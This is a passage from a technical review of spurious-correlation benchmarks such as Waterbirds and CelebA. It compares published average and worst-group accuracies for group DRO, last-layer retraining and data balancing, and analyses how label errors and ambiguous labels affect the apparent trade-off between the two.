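Several assumptions of the linear theory fail for the networks used on Waterbirds and CelebA, which have far more weights than training examples. Many different classifiers can then achieve equal margins, including some that rely on the background, so equal margins no longer guarantee that a network has learned the core rule. Puli and colleagues acknowledge this, and their evidence that margin control helps such networks is experimental.

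The best networks may also never get close to the max-margin classifier, which is a limit of training. The linear classifier was trained for 50,000 passes, whereas Puli and colleagues trained their networks for 20 passes on CelebA and 100 on Waterbirds. A CelebA network with a loss of 0.4 is far from the limit, so statistical skew probably describes it better than a theorem about fully trained classifiers. The theorem better describes the unregularized networks of Sagawa and colleagues, which fitted nearly all their training examples.

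The effect of the learning rate carries over to at least one modern pretrained network. Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned a Swin Transformer, an image model pretrained on ImageNet, and found that higher learning rates gave higher worst-group accuracy on both CelebA and Waterbirds. Their plots rescale each quantity separately, so they show the direction of the effect more clearly than its size. CelebA may also lack a perfect core feature, so improvements there show that a training method is useful, but not that it works through the mechanism proposed for data with a perfect core feature.

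The Waterbirds experiment on model size connects the theory to pretrained networks most closely, because it trained a linear classifier on top of a fixed pretrained network. All the models received the same features from that network, so the features contained enough information about the birds to reach at least the best small model's worst-group accuracy. The large models' shortfall of about sixteen points must therefore come from training the final classifier, not from the photographs or the pretrained features.

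## What happens to both accuracies when training or features improve

If the trade-off among trained models comes mainly from how people train them, better training should shrink it, but if the models are already at a frontier, any method that raises worst-group accuracy must lower the average. Published pairs of average and worst-group accuracies can help distinguish these cases, and the oldest pairs for three of the four datasets come from Sagawa and colleagues.

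### Group DRO and strong regularization

Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 image networks with ERM and with group DRO. They first used the standard L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights, and then one 10,000 times stronger on Waterbirds and 1,000 times stronger on CelebA. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then worst-group accuracy.

| Dataset and penalty | Method | Training examples | Test examples |
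|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | ERM | 100.0% / 100.0% | 97.3% / 60.0% |
| Waterbirds, standard | Group DRO | 100.0% / 100.0% | 97.4% / 76.9% |
| Waterbirds, strong | ERM | 97.6% / 35.7% | 95.7% / 21.3% |
| Waterbirds, strong | Group DRO | 99.1% / 97.5% | 96.6% / 84.6% |
| CelebA, standard | ERM | 100.0% / 99.9% | 94.8% / 41.1% |
| CelebA, standard | Group DRO | 100.0% / 100.0% | 94.7% / 41.1% |
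| CelebA, strong | ERM | 95.7% / 40.4% | 95.8% / 37.8% |
| CelebA, strong | Group DRO | 95.0% / 93.4% | 93.5% / 86.7% |

With the strong penalty, group DRO has higher average and worst-group accuracy than ERM on Waterbirds. On CelebA, it gains 49 points on the worst group and loses 2.3 on average. The Waterbirds comparison favors group DRO because the strong penalty made ERM worse on both measures. The standard penalty allows a fairer comparison. With it, group DRO gains 17 points on the worst group in Waterbirds with no loss of average accuracy, so the ERM network was not on the trade-off frontier.

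The training accuracies help explain the difference between the datasets. With the standard penalty, the problem is purely one of generalization. With the strong penalty, ERM already misclassifies most of the worst group during training. On Waterbirds, its average training accuracy is lower too (97.6%, against 99.1% for group DRO). This can happen because ERM minimizes average loss plus the penalty, not the number of errors.

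On CelebA, group DRO's average accuracy is 0.7 points lower than ERM's on the training examples and 2.3 points lower on the test examples. More than two thirds of the test gap therefore comes from group DRO generalizing less well than ERM, and that part could shrink with more data.

Generalization also differs between groups. In the strongly regularized group DRO network for Waterbirds, accuracy on the smallest group was 15.4 points lower on test examples than on training examples, compared with 1.0 point for the largest group. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added a term $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's number of training examples and $C$ is a constant they tuned. The term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds over land as for the 3,498 landbirds over land, so training gives the smaller group more weight. On Waterbirds, adding the term raised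 worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, it raised worst-group accuracy by 1.1 points and lowered average accuracy by 0.1 points.

A wider search over settings gave the results that later papers usually cite for group DRO, such as 93.5% average and 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. Training in that search stopped at the epoch with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. Under this rule, a gain of a tenth of a point in worst-group accuracy outweighs any loss in average accuracy. Published accuracy pairs chosen this way probably overstate how much average accuracy someone who cares about both would have to give up.

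Idrissi and colleagues compared seven training methods on the four datasets. When they instead selected models by average validation accuracy, mean worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, tested whether networks that rely on the background have also learned to recognize the birds. They trained networks on Waterbirds with ERM and tested them on images of the birds on a plain grey background. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% with the backgrounds to 93.7% without them. Even for a network trained without any minority examples, it rose from 38.4% to 94%.

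Their method, deep feature reweighting, uses this knowledge of the birds. It has three steps:

1. Train a network with ERM on all the training data.
2. Discard its last layer, which turns the network's internal features into a prediction.
3. Fit a new last layer on a small set of held-out examples with equal numbers from every group.

On Waterbirds, the held-out set has 133 examples per group. Kirichenko and colleagues fit the new layer ten times on different balanced samples and average the weights. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights tends to remove unnecessary features from the layer.

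Retraining the last layer took the Waterbirds network from 98.1% average and 74.9% worst-group accuracy to 94.2% and 92.9%. Both are higher than group DRO's 93.5% and 91.4%, although the differences are not much larger than chance could produce. The comparison also isn't quite even, because retraining fits the last layer on validation images that group DRO used only for choosing settings. Those images include more than twice as many waterbirds over land as the training set.

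The 3.9-point loss in average accuracy roughly triples the number of errors. In 4,795 photographs with the same mix of groups as the training set, the original network would make about 91 errors and the retrained one about 278. Given the retrained network's worst-group accuracy, at most about 17 of its errors can be in the minority groups. It would therefore make at least 261 errors on birds over their usual background, where the original would make at most 77. This is an increase of at least 184 errors on ordinary photographs, and the background had probably helped the original network avoid many of them.

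*Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) reports a similar gain on the worst group of Waterbirds, from 72.9% to 92.6%, but finds that overall accuracy rises. The findings on overall accuracy differ because of how the average is weighted. The test set is split evenly between backgrounds, unlike the training set. If retraining gains 15 points on the minority groups and loses 4 on the majority groups, the average falls by 3 points when groups are weighted by their shares of the training set and rises by 5.5 when the minority and majority groups are weighted equally.

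The same paper applied the method to ISIC, a set of skin-lesion photographs in which a visible patch is the spurious feature. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, while accuracy on benign lesions without a patch fell significantly and overall accuracy fell slightly. Neither group has patches, so the method seems more likely to have lowered the threshold for predicting "malignant" than to have stopped the classifier from using patches.

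*On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022) used last-layer retraining to find out what group DRO changes in a network. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ERM and 90.6% with group DRO. After the last layer of each network was retrained, it was 91.1% with ERM and about 90% with group DRO. Retraining didn't improve the best group DRO networks on any of the three datasets tested, so group DRO seems to work mainly by changing how the last layer weights the features. Like class-score scaling, group DRO and last-layer retraining mostly move a model along a curve of average against worst-group accuracy, and the features determine that curve.

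### Balancing the data and discarding it

A simpler approach is to balance the training data. Idrissi and colleagues tried balancing classes and balancing groups, either by sampling rare examples more often or by subsampling common ones. Subsampling Waterbirds to equal groups leaves 224 of its 4,795 training images, and a pretrained network fine-tuned on them had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1%, the highest of any method they compared. On MultiNLI, where subsampling leaves 4% of the data, worst-group accuracy was only 68.9%, compared with 78.0% for group DRO.

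Idrissi and colleagues report only worst-group accuracies, but both figures are available for the subsampled CelebA network described earlier, which had 88.9% average and 84.9% worst-group accuracy. ERM networks usually have about 95% average accuracy on CelebA, so discarding most of the data lowers average accuracy by about six points. Most of that loss isn't necessary, since Group DRO reached 92.9% average and 88.9% worst-group accuracy on the same dataset, though with a different network.

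Last-layer retraining discards data too, but only for the last layer, so the features are still learned from the whole training set. It has higher worst-group accuracy than full subsampling on Waterbirds (92.9% against 89.1%), CelebA (88.3% against 85.6%) and MultiNLI (74.7% against 68.9%).

Balancing the classes requires no group labels, but *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that its effect depends on which class the small groups belong to. In CelebA, the only very small group, blond men, belongs to the rarer class. Discarding non-blond people until the classes are equal raises the share of blond men from 0.9% to 2.9%, and worst-group accuracy improves. In Waterbirds, the rarer class is waterbirds, so balancing discards landbirds, including about 128 of the 184 pictured over water, and worst-group accuracy falls.

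When the rarer class was sampled more often or given more weight in the loss, worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during long training and ended up no higher than without balancing. LaBonte and colleagues believe that the networks overfitted the few minority examples by training on them repeatedly. Idrissi and colleagues had good results on CelebA with more frequent sampling, but they used group labels to decide when to stop training.

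Unequal classes may also explain part of the average cost of last-layer retraining. Equal groups imply equal classes, so the new layer predicts the rarer label more readily than the training mix justifies. If the features leave any doubt about the label, this lowers average accuracy, and it would do so even in a dataset without a spurious feature. The losses that Kirichenko and colleagues report fit this explanation:

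| Dataset | Ratio of larger to smaller class | Average accuracy lost by retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | about 1 | 0.7 points |
| Waterbirds | 3.3 | 3.9 points |
| CelebA | 5.7 | 4.0 points |
| CivilComments | 7.9 | 4.9 points |

The order is the same in both columns, but four datasets that differ in many other ways are weak evidence.

Shrinking the training set can also affect the two accuracies differently. In *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness*, Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on random subsets of Waterbirds. As the subsets shrank, average accuracy stayed high while worst-group accuracy fell substantially. A random tenth of the data would contain only about six waterbirds over land, leaving the networks few examples from which to learn that group.

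They also used many different rules to select a tenth of the data, and found that networks trained on these subsets could have similar average accuracy but very different worst-group accuracy. For any given average accuracy, only the highest worst-group accuracy can be on the frontier, so most of these networks were below it. Dharmasiri and colleagues treat random subsets with groups of equal size as an upper bound, because choosing them requires group labels. On Waterbirds, a tenth of the data can't have equal groups, because that would require 120 waterbirds on land backgrounds and there are only 56.

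### Better features

If the features determine the curve, better features should raise both accuracies. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on Waterbirds and 78 on CelebA, with different architectures and kinds of pretraining. Even before retraining, networks with higher average accuracy tended to have higher worst-group accuracy. Worst-group accuracy after retraining rose almost linearly with the original network's average accuracy, by about four points for each additional point.

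This is the opposite of a trade-off, but it comes from comparing different networks. Each network still has its own curve, and retraining can lower its average accuracy.

Their best results came from ConvNext Large, a newer image network pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs. After last-layer retraining, its worst-group accuracy was 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Its average accuracy on Waterbirds must therefore be at least 97.2%. The 2019 ERM network had a similar average, 97.3%, but its worst-group accuracy was 37 points lower. Retraining can't have lowered ConvNext's average on Waterbirds by more than 2.8 points.

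Much of this improvement comes from pretraining. The pretraining data has classes for many of the bird species in Waterbirds, and a version of ConvNext Large reached 94% worst-group accuracy with only its last layer trained on Waterbirds images. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds is a poor test of how well a method learns features. But the origin of the features doesn't affect whether a trade-off is forced, because a forced trade-off would limit any network, pretrained or not.

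Pretraining matters much less on CelebA than on Waterbirds. Starting a ResNet-50 from supervised pretraining instead of random weights raised worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining from 56% to 94% on Waterbirds, but only from 86% to 88% on CelebA. CelebA has 34 times as many training images, enough for the model to learn about hair without pretraining. The remaining errors are therefore more likely to come from the small number of blond men, ambiguous photographs or wrong labels.

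Another way to improve features is to show the network objects on other backgrounds. Kirichenko and colleagues tried this on nine broad classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They retrained the network's last layer on a mixture of ordinary images and images with swapped backgrounds. Accuracy improved on images with random backgrounds and fell only slightly on ordinary ones. They attribute the small loss to the fact that backgrounds help predict the class in ordinary photographs. If so, part of the loss may be unavoidable with these features.

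In *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) use CLIP, a general vision-language model that matches images with text, instead of balanced examples. They use CLIP to find the parts of each picture that correspond to the word "bird". They then train a network to keep features of the bird separate from other features and to predict from the bird features alone.

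Liu, Liu and colleagues motivate their method with a training set in which every waterbird is over water and every landbird over land. A perfect bird classifier and a perfect background classifier then both have an average accuracy of 100%. A model can ignore the background without losing accuracy in that case, but choosing to do so requires information from outside the data, because the labels fit both classifiers equally well. They use CLIP for this, but it has learned spurious correlations of its own. They try to limit the effect of those correlations by querying CLIP only about "bird", which doesn't distinguish the two labels.

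### The cost on each dataset

The table shows the most informative pairs side by side. "Training shares" means an average that weights each group by its share of the training set.

| Dataset and model | Method | Source and year | Average | Worst group | Type of average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | ERM | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 97.3% | 60.0% | Training shares |
| | Group DRO, standard penalty | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 97.4% | 76.9% | Training shares |
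| | Group DRO, tuned | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 93.5% | 91.4% | Training shares |
| | ERM | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 98.1% | 74.9% | Training shares |
| | Last layer retrained | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 94.2% | 92.9% | Training shares |
| Waterbirds, ConvNext Large | Last layer retrained | Izmailov and colleagues, 2022 | at least 97.2% | 97.2% | Any shares |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | ERM, tuned | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 94.9% | 47.8% | Training shares |
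| | Group DRO, tuned | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 92.9% | 88.9% | Training shares |
| | ERM | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 95.3% | 46.9% | Training shares |
| | Last layer retrained | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 91.3% | 88.3% | Training shares |
| | Spread Spurious Attribute | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 92.8% | 89.8% | Training shares |
| CelebA, ConvNext Large | Last layer retrained | Izmailov and colleagues, 2022 | at least 92.2% | 92.2% | Any shares |
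| MultiNLI, BERT | ERM, tuned | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 82.8% | 66.4% | Training shares |
| | Group DRO, tuned | Sagawa and colleagues, 2019 | 81.4% | 77.7% | Training shares |
| | Last layer retrained | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 82.1% | 74.7% | Training shares |
| CivilComments, BERT | ERM | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 92.1% | 55.6% | As reported; groups overlap |
| | Just Train Twice | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 91.1% | 69.3% | As reported; groups overlap |
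| | Group DRO | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 88.9% | 69.9% | As reported; groups overlap |
| | Last layer retrained | Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022 | 87.2% | 70.1% | As reported; groups overlap |

(Spread Spurious Attribute uses the group labels of the validation set to infer group labels for the training set.)

On Waterbirds, better features have reduced the loss in average accuracy, but better methods alone have not. With a ResNet-50, tuned group DRO had an average accuracy 3.5 points below ERM's in 2019, and last-layer retraining lost 3.9 points in 2022. The ConvNext network is better than both of these robust ResNet-50 networks, by at least 3 points on average and at least 4 points on the worst group, so neither of them can have been on the frontier of all classifiers. The table can't rule out a frontier somewhere above 97.2%.

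Results on CelebA have changed much less. The best pair of accuracies from 2022 is almost the same as group DRO's from 2019, and the 0.9-point difference in worst-group accuracy is fewer than two blond men in the test set. The loss in average accuracy relative to ERM was 2.0 points in 2019 and 2.5 in 2022. ConvNext raised worst-group accuracy to 92.2%, but its guaranteed average is still 3 points below the ERM average from 2022, so it is unclear whether the loss has shrunk.

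A forced trade-off would produce a stable drop in average accuracy like this, but we would also expect one from methods that learn from the same 1,387 blond men and choose their settings by worst-group accuracy alone. Even so, group DRO's average and worst-group accuracies are both higher than the 92.2% and 82.1% that Seo and Han got by scaling an ERM network, which suggests that their curve was below the frontier too.

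On MultiNLI, the loss of average accuracy was small from the start, at 1.4 points for group DRO. Last-layer retraining halved that loss to 0.7 points, but its worst-group accuracy was 3 points lower than group DRO's, so neither method is better on both measures. Giving rare groups more weight in training did worse than ERM on both, with 81.2% average and 64.8% worst-group accuracy. A loss of average accuracy therefore doesn't always come with a gain in worst-group accuracy.

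On CivilComments, the loss in average accuracy depends mostly on the method. Just Train Twice gained 13.7 points on the worst group and lost one point on average. Last-layer retraining lost 4.9 points on average and ended up less than a point higher than Just Train Twice on the worst group, which is within the variation between runs. Correct-n-Contrast, which Kirichenko and colleagues also compared, had an average accuracy of only 81.7% and a worst-group accuracy of 68.9%. Most of the loss in average accuracy is therefore avoidable with the same kind of language model. But none of these methods gets far above 70% on the worst group, which could be because of the models or the ambiguous labels that Puli and colleagues suspect in this dataset.

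## Label errors in the benchmarks and groups defined by recorded labels

The argument that these benchmarks don't force a trade-off assumes that the core feature determines the recorded label. Any dataset this large contains some wrong labels, and even an error rate of one or two percent can matter. An example's group depends on its recorded label, so a mislabeled example is also in the wrong group. Under some conditions, most of these mislabeled examples end up in the smallest groups.

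### How 2% of wrong labels can become 28% of a group

A hypothetical dataset contains 10,000 bird photographs, half of them of waterbirds. The background matches the true class in 95% of the photographs, and 2% of the labels are then flipped at random.

| | Label correct | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Background agrees with the true class | 9,310 | 190 |
| Background disagrees with the true class | 490 | 10 |

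If a bird on its usual background has its label flipped, the recorded label no longer matches the background, so the bird falls in a recorded minority group. The recorded minority groups therefore contain 490 correctly labelled birds and 190 wrongly labelled ones, an error rate of 27.9%. In the recorded majority groups, only 10 of 9,320 labels are wrong.

A classifier that always names the true class matches 98% of all recorded labels, but only 490 of the 680 in the minority groups, or 72.1%. It could match more of them only by misnaming some birds on purpose. The flips are random, so nothing in a photograph reveals which labels are wrong. Suppose the classifier names the true class of every bird on an unusual background, but of only a randomly chosen fraction $u$ of the birds on their usual background. Measured against the recorded labels,

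$$\mathrm{Acc}_{\text{minority}} = \frac{490 + 190(1-u)}{680}, \qquad \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{majority}} = \frac{9310\,u}{9320}, \qquad \mathrm{Avg} = 0.068 + 0.912\,u.$$

Lowering $u$ raises accuracy on the minority groups and reduces it on the majority groups. The two accuracies are equal at $u \approx 0.782$, where both they and the average are 78.1%. Compared with always predicting the true class, this rule matches about 41 more of the wrong labels and about 2,030 fewer of the correct ones.

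No other rule has a higher worst-group accuracy. This can be shown with a weighted mean of the two group accuracies, with a weight of 0.219 on the majority and 0.781 on the minority. For a bird on its usual background, both answers add the same amount to this mean. For a bird on an unusual background, the true class adds more. The highest possible weighted mean is therefore 78.1%, and the lower of the two accuracies cannot exceed their weighted mean.

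| Rule | Recorded labels (average / worst group) | True classes (average / worst group) |
|---|---|---|
| Always name the true class | 98.0% / 72.1% | 100% / 100% |
| Misname 21.8% of birds on their usual background | 78.1% / 78.1% | 79.3% / 78.2% |

When accuracy is measured against the true classes, one classifier has both the best average accuracy and the best worst-group accuracy, so no trade-off is forced. Measuring against the recorded labels does force a trade-off, in which each point gained in worst-group accuracy lowers average accuracy by about 3.3 points. That gain comes entirely from agreeing with wrong labels, so someone who wants birds classified correctly should not want it.

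As in the earlier example with 1% of labels flipped, naming the true class remains the average-optimal rule, but worst-group accuracy suffers. The wrong labels in the small recorded minority all came from a group 19 times as large. If the background agrees with the true class in a share $p$ of examples and a share $\varepsilon$ of labels is flipped, the share of wrong labels in the recorded minority is

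$$\frac{p\,\varepsilon}{p\,\varepsilon + (1-p)(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

| Labels flipped (with $p = 0.95$) | Wrong labels in the recorded minority | True-class classifier (average / worst group) | Highest possible worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.7% | 99.5% / 91.3% | 92.0% |
| 1% | 16.1% | 99.0% / 83.9% | 86.1% |
| 2% | 27.9% | 98.0% / 72.1% | 78.1% |
| 5% | 50.0% | 95.0% / 50.0% | 66.6% |

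All this depends on the background going with the true class. If someone first recorded the labels, with 2% of them wrong, and then chose a background to match each recorded label 95% of the time, every group would contain 2% wrong labels. The true-class classifier would then be 98% accurate in each group and on average. The bird would also be a better guide to the label than the background (98% against 95%), so no trade-off would arise. (In Colored MNIST the colour follows the recorded label too, but there the digit is the less reliable of the two.)

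CelebA uses existing photographs of people, so errors in the hair-colour labels can concentrate in the small groups. Waterbirds should be less prone to this, because Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds according to the recorded labels.

### Three misplaced species in Waterbirds

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) reported that some landbirds in Waterbirds are labelled "waterbird" and attributed the errors to similar species names. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) identifies the species as the western wood pewee, the eastern towhee and the western meadowlark. Two of them share the word "western" with the western gull and the western grebe, which are waterbirds. A species table in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026)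 still marks all three landbirds as water birds, although it marks the green-tailed towhee as a land bird.

The other fault is that some of the backgrounds already contained birds. A picture labelled "landbird" may therefore show both a landbird and a waterbird. An extra bird on a lake is probably a waterbird, so it agrees with the label in the majority groups and contradicts it in the minority groups. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues removed such pictures by hand.

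The bird photographs come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 images of 200 species. If the three species have the average number of images, they make up about 1.5% of the dataset and 6.5% of the recorded waterbirds. A classifier that predicted every bird's true class would then score about 93.5% on waterbirds over land.

Even so, these errors don't force a trade-off. They affect whole species, so the species still determines the recorded label, and a classifier that called every meadowlark a waterbird could match all the labels. Some networks seem to have learned part of this rule. Izmailov and colleagues' ConvNext network had a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds, which is higher than a classifier that always predicted the true class should get.

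CUB also has errors in the labels of individual images. Anderson, Gwilliam and colleagues (2020), in *Facing the Hard Problems in FGVC*, cite an earlier finding that about 4% of its species labels are wrong. When they used corrected labels and dropped 252 images of species outside the 200, every classifier they tried became 2 to 3 points more accurate at naming species. Many of the errors are probably between two species of gull or two species of sparrow, which doesn't change the label in Waterbirds. Errors that label a waterbird as a landbird, or the reverse, are likely to affect well below 4% of images, and the share should be about the same on both backgrounds.

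### Accuracy on the corrected labels

Jo and colleagues report results for both versions of the dataset and weight the average by each group's share of the training data. Their method extends group DRO to guard against shifts within groups as well as between them.

| Method | Original labels (average / worst group) | Corrected labels (average / worst group) |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 92.7% / 90.6% | 94.7% / 94.1% |
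| Method of Jo and colleagues | 92.6% / 90.8% | 96.3% / 95.1% |

With corrected labels, average and worst-group accuracy rise for both methods, and the second method's average error rate halves. Label errors may therefore account for part of the average accuracy that robust methods appear to lose on Waterbirds. ERM's average accuracy would probably rise with corrected labels too, so not all of the improvement can be counted as a reduction in the trade-off.

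The gains in average accuracy (2.0 and 3.7 points) are also too large to come from corrected test labels alone. Scoring the same predictions against corrected labels could add at most 1.5 points, if the three species have the usual number of images. The rest must come from differences between the trained models. Correct training labels could be one cause, and the correction may also have made the training set easier. About 95% of the mislabeled landbirds in the training set are over water. If the correction changed their labels but not their backgrounds, it added nearly 70 images to the group of landbirds over water, which originally had 184.

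The label errors had also made a harder test look easier. Jo and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which the waterbirds over land are all waterfowl in training and all seabirds in testing. Group DRO scored 91.7% on the worst group in this shifted version, above its 90.6% on the ordinary test. The shifted version left out the three misplaced species, which the ordinary test included. After the labels were corrected, group DRO scored 94.1% on the ordinary test, and the shifted test was the harder of the two.

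Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues make the larger claim that fixing both faults raised ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60% to 80.8%. The 60% figure comes from Sagawa and colleagues, who trained their network differently. Other ERM networks had already reached 72.6% and 74.9% on the original labels, so training differences alone could explain most of the 21-point gain. In the same kind of comparison, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 91.4% on the original data, as reported by Sagawa and colleagues, to 89.3% on the corrected data.

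Their results on the corrected data are more useful when compared with each other:

| Method, corrected Waterbirds | Average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 94.0% | 80.8% |
| Group DRO | 94.4% | 89.3% |
| MaskTune | 93.0% | 86.4% |

MaskTune fine-tunes a trained network on images after covering the parts the network relied on most. ERM's worst-group accuracy is still 13 points below its average accuracy, so wrong labels explain only part of its failure. Group DRO raises worst-group accuracy by 8.5 points without lowering average accuracy. But if the average is taken over the evenly split test set, a gain on the minority groups would raise it almost automatically.

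### Hair colour in CelebA

In *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022) had two people independently label 1,000 CelebA images, and the two disagreed about blond hair in 101 of them. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate face images, which can arise when two websites publish the same photograph. The dataset's own blond labels conflict in 112 of these pairs, or 2.2%. Of the 1,606 images labelled "blond" in these pairs, 7% have a duplicate labelled "not blond".

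The conflict rate limits how accurate any classifier can be. If a photograph has probability $q$ of being labelled "blond", and duplicates are labelled independently, a pair conflicts with probability $2q(1-q)$. The best guess is wrong with probability $\min(q, 1-q)$, which lies between half the conflict probability and all of it. With a conflict rate of 2.2%, even the best classifier would therefore err on 1.1% to 2.2% of images, provided that the duplicates are typical and that editing didn't change anyone's apparent hair colour. ERM networks err on 4% to 5%, so label noise would account for roughly a quarter to a half of their errors.

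Hair colour in CelebA therefore doesn't fully predict the recorded label. The effect on worst-group accuracy depends on which images have wrong labels, and Wu and colleagues don't split the blond labels by gender. Blond men are the smallest group, so even rare errors could affect a large share of them. A tenth of the recorded blond men in the training set would be wrong if annotators mislabelled only about one non-blond man in 480 as blond. For a tenth of the recorded blond women to be wrong, annotators would have to mislabel one non-blond woman in 32.

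Baldness shows that errors are concentrated under rare labels in this dataset. Wu and colleagues checked 500 images labelled "bald" and found 43.4% of the labels wrong, compared with 0.41% of the "not bald" labels. Only about 3% of the images in the duplicate pairs are labelled "bald". These figures imply that annotators mislabelled only about 1.3% of the people with hair as bald, yet these people made up over two fifths of the recorded bald group.

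The accuracy of trained networks sets a rough limit on such errors among blond men. If a share $m$ of the men recorded as blond looked just like other non-blond men, no classifier could have a worst-group accuracy above about $1/(1+m)$, by the same reasoning as in the bird example. ConvNext's worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on CelebA therefore suggests that $m$ is at most about 8%, though the test group is so small that the real limit could be several points higher.

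The gender labels also matter, because they help define the groups. In the same audit, 4.2% of the "male" labels were wrong. If the women mislabelled as men were blond as often as other women, they would account for about 690 of the 1,387 recorded blond men. That estimate is probably too high, since it rests on 21 images and people whose gender is hard to judge from a cropped face are not typical. These errors don't lower the best possible accuracy, because a classifier that recognizes blond hair is still right about a blond woman recorded as a man. However, they mean that the worst-group figure no longer measures the classifier's accuracy on blond men.

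Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, measure how much harder a spurious correlation makes a task by comparing an ERM model with one trained to give every group equal weight. The measure became less reliable when they added errors to the Waterbirds background labels.

### Labels with no clear answer

Wu and colleagues estimated error rates only for the 12 attributes on which their two annotators agreed at least 95% of the time, which excluded blond hair, at 89.9%. A person with dark blond hair may have no correct label to compare with the recorded one. *MAAD-Face* (2020) used human checks to estimate that CelebA's labels are 85% accurate over all attributes, but that figure combines mistakes with matters of taste, such as whether a nose is pointy, and is weak evidence about blond hair.

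Disagreement between people is also different from unpredictable labels. Suppose one annotator always calls dark blond hair "blond", another never does, and one person in ten has such hair. They disagree on 10% of the photographs, but a classifier could learn either annotator's rule perfectly. The labels become noisy only if the dataset mixes the two. This may be why Wu and colleagues' annotators disagreed on 10.1% of images while the dataset's own labels conflicted on only 2.2% of the duplicates. (The annotators also saw only cropped faces, which can hide part of the hair.)

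Unclear cases can also force a trade-off, but a much smaller one than random errors do. Suppose that 1% of men are clearly blond, 97% are clearly not, and 2% have dark blond hair that annotators record as "blond" 40% of the time. Men recorded as blond are then 1.8% of all men, and nearly half of them are unclear cases.

| Answer for dark blond men | Recorded blond men | Recorded non-blond men | All men |
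|---|---|---|---|
| "Not blond" | 55.6% | 100% | 99.2% |
| "Blond" | 100% | 98.8% | 98.8% |

Answering "not blond" for men with dark blond hair gives higher average accuracy, because that is their more common label. Answering "blond" instead lowers average accuracy among men by 0.4 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 44 points. With random label errors, raising worst-group accuracy by six points lowers average accuracy by 20. The trade-off is smaller for dark blond hair because a classifier can recognize it and change its answer for those men alone, whereas it can't tell which birds were randomly mislabelled. Published results on CelebA look more like the dark blond case, with large gains on blond men and a loss of a few points in average accuracy, although poorly trained networks produce the same pattern.

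Neither answer for dark blond hair is wrong, so agreeing with the recorded label isn't a mistake, and correcting the labels won't help. The only options are to define the boundary more exactly, drop the unclear images or add another label. Wu and colleagues did something similar when they cleaned the labels for whether a person's mouth is slightly open. They dropped 166 unusable images and marked another 797 as not showing enough to decide.

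### Judgement in the text datasets

Unclear cases are probably more common in the text datasets, where the label itself is a judgement. Liu and colleagues print two CivilComments examples whose labels a reasonable reader could reverse. "I doubt that anyone cares whether you believe it or not" is labelled non-toxic, and "She hates men because that's what her mother taught her" is labelled toxic.

Taking a majority vote reduces this kind of noise but doesn't remove it. Suppose 60% of readers would call a comment toxic, and eleven readers chosen at random vote on it. The majority will call it toxic only 75% of the time, so the recorded label goes against the more common opinion in one case out of four, even though nobody has made a mistake. If 80% of readers would call the comment toxic, the majority will do so 99% of the time.

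The smallest groups are again the most vulnerable to label errors. Among CivilComments training comments that mention no identity, about 148,000 are labeled non-toxic and 12,731 toxic. If 1% of the non-toxic comments in this set had been mislabeled as toxic, they would make up about 12% of the group recorded as toxic.

In one MultiNLI pair, the premise says that emergency physicians "may not" have the time or interest, and the hypothesis says that patients have both, "unlike emergency physicians". The recorded label is entailment, but a strict reader would answer "neutral", because the premise leaves open whether the physicians have the time. Mistakes matter too, since if crowdworkers had recorded 2% of the contradictions with a negation word as neutral, about 11% of the recorded neutral pairs with negation would be wrong.

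Still, the labels don't explain most of BERT's errors on MultiNLI. With ordinary training, BERT reaches 82.3% average and 66.1% worst-group accuracy, while DeBERTa-Large, a stronger language model, reaches 90.2% and 81.2%. Any limit the labels impose must be above DeBERTa-Large's results.

Bell and colleagues also give a reason to doubt that negation is the main difficulty in MultiNLI. They compared the probabilities that the equally weighted model and the ERM model gave to the recorded labels in the worst group. The log ratio was 2.39 on CelebA, 1.32 on Waterbirds and 1.00 on CivilComments, but −0.15 on MultiNLI, where balancing the groups did not help. Low worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI may therefore come mostly from pairs that are hard or unclear for other reasons.

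### Chance in small test groups

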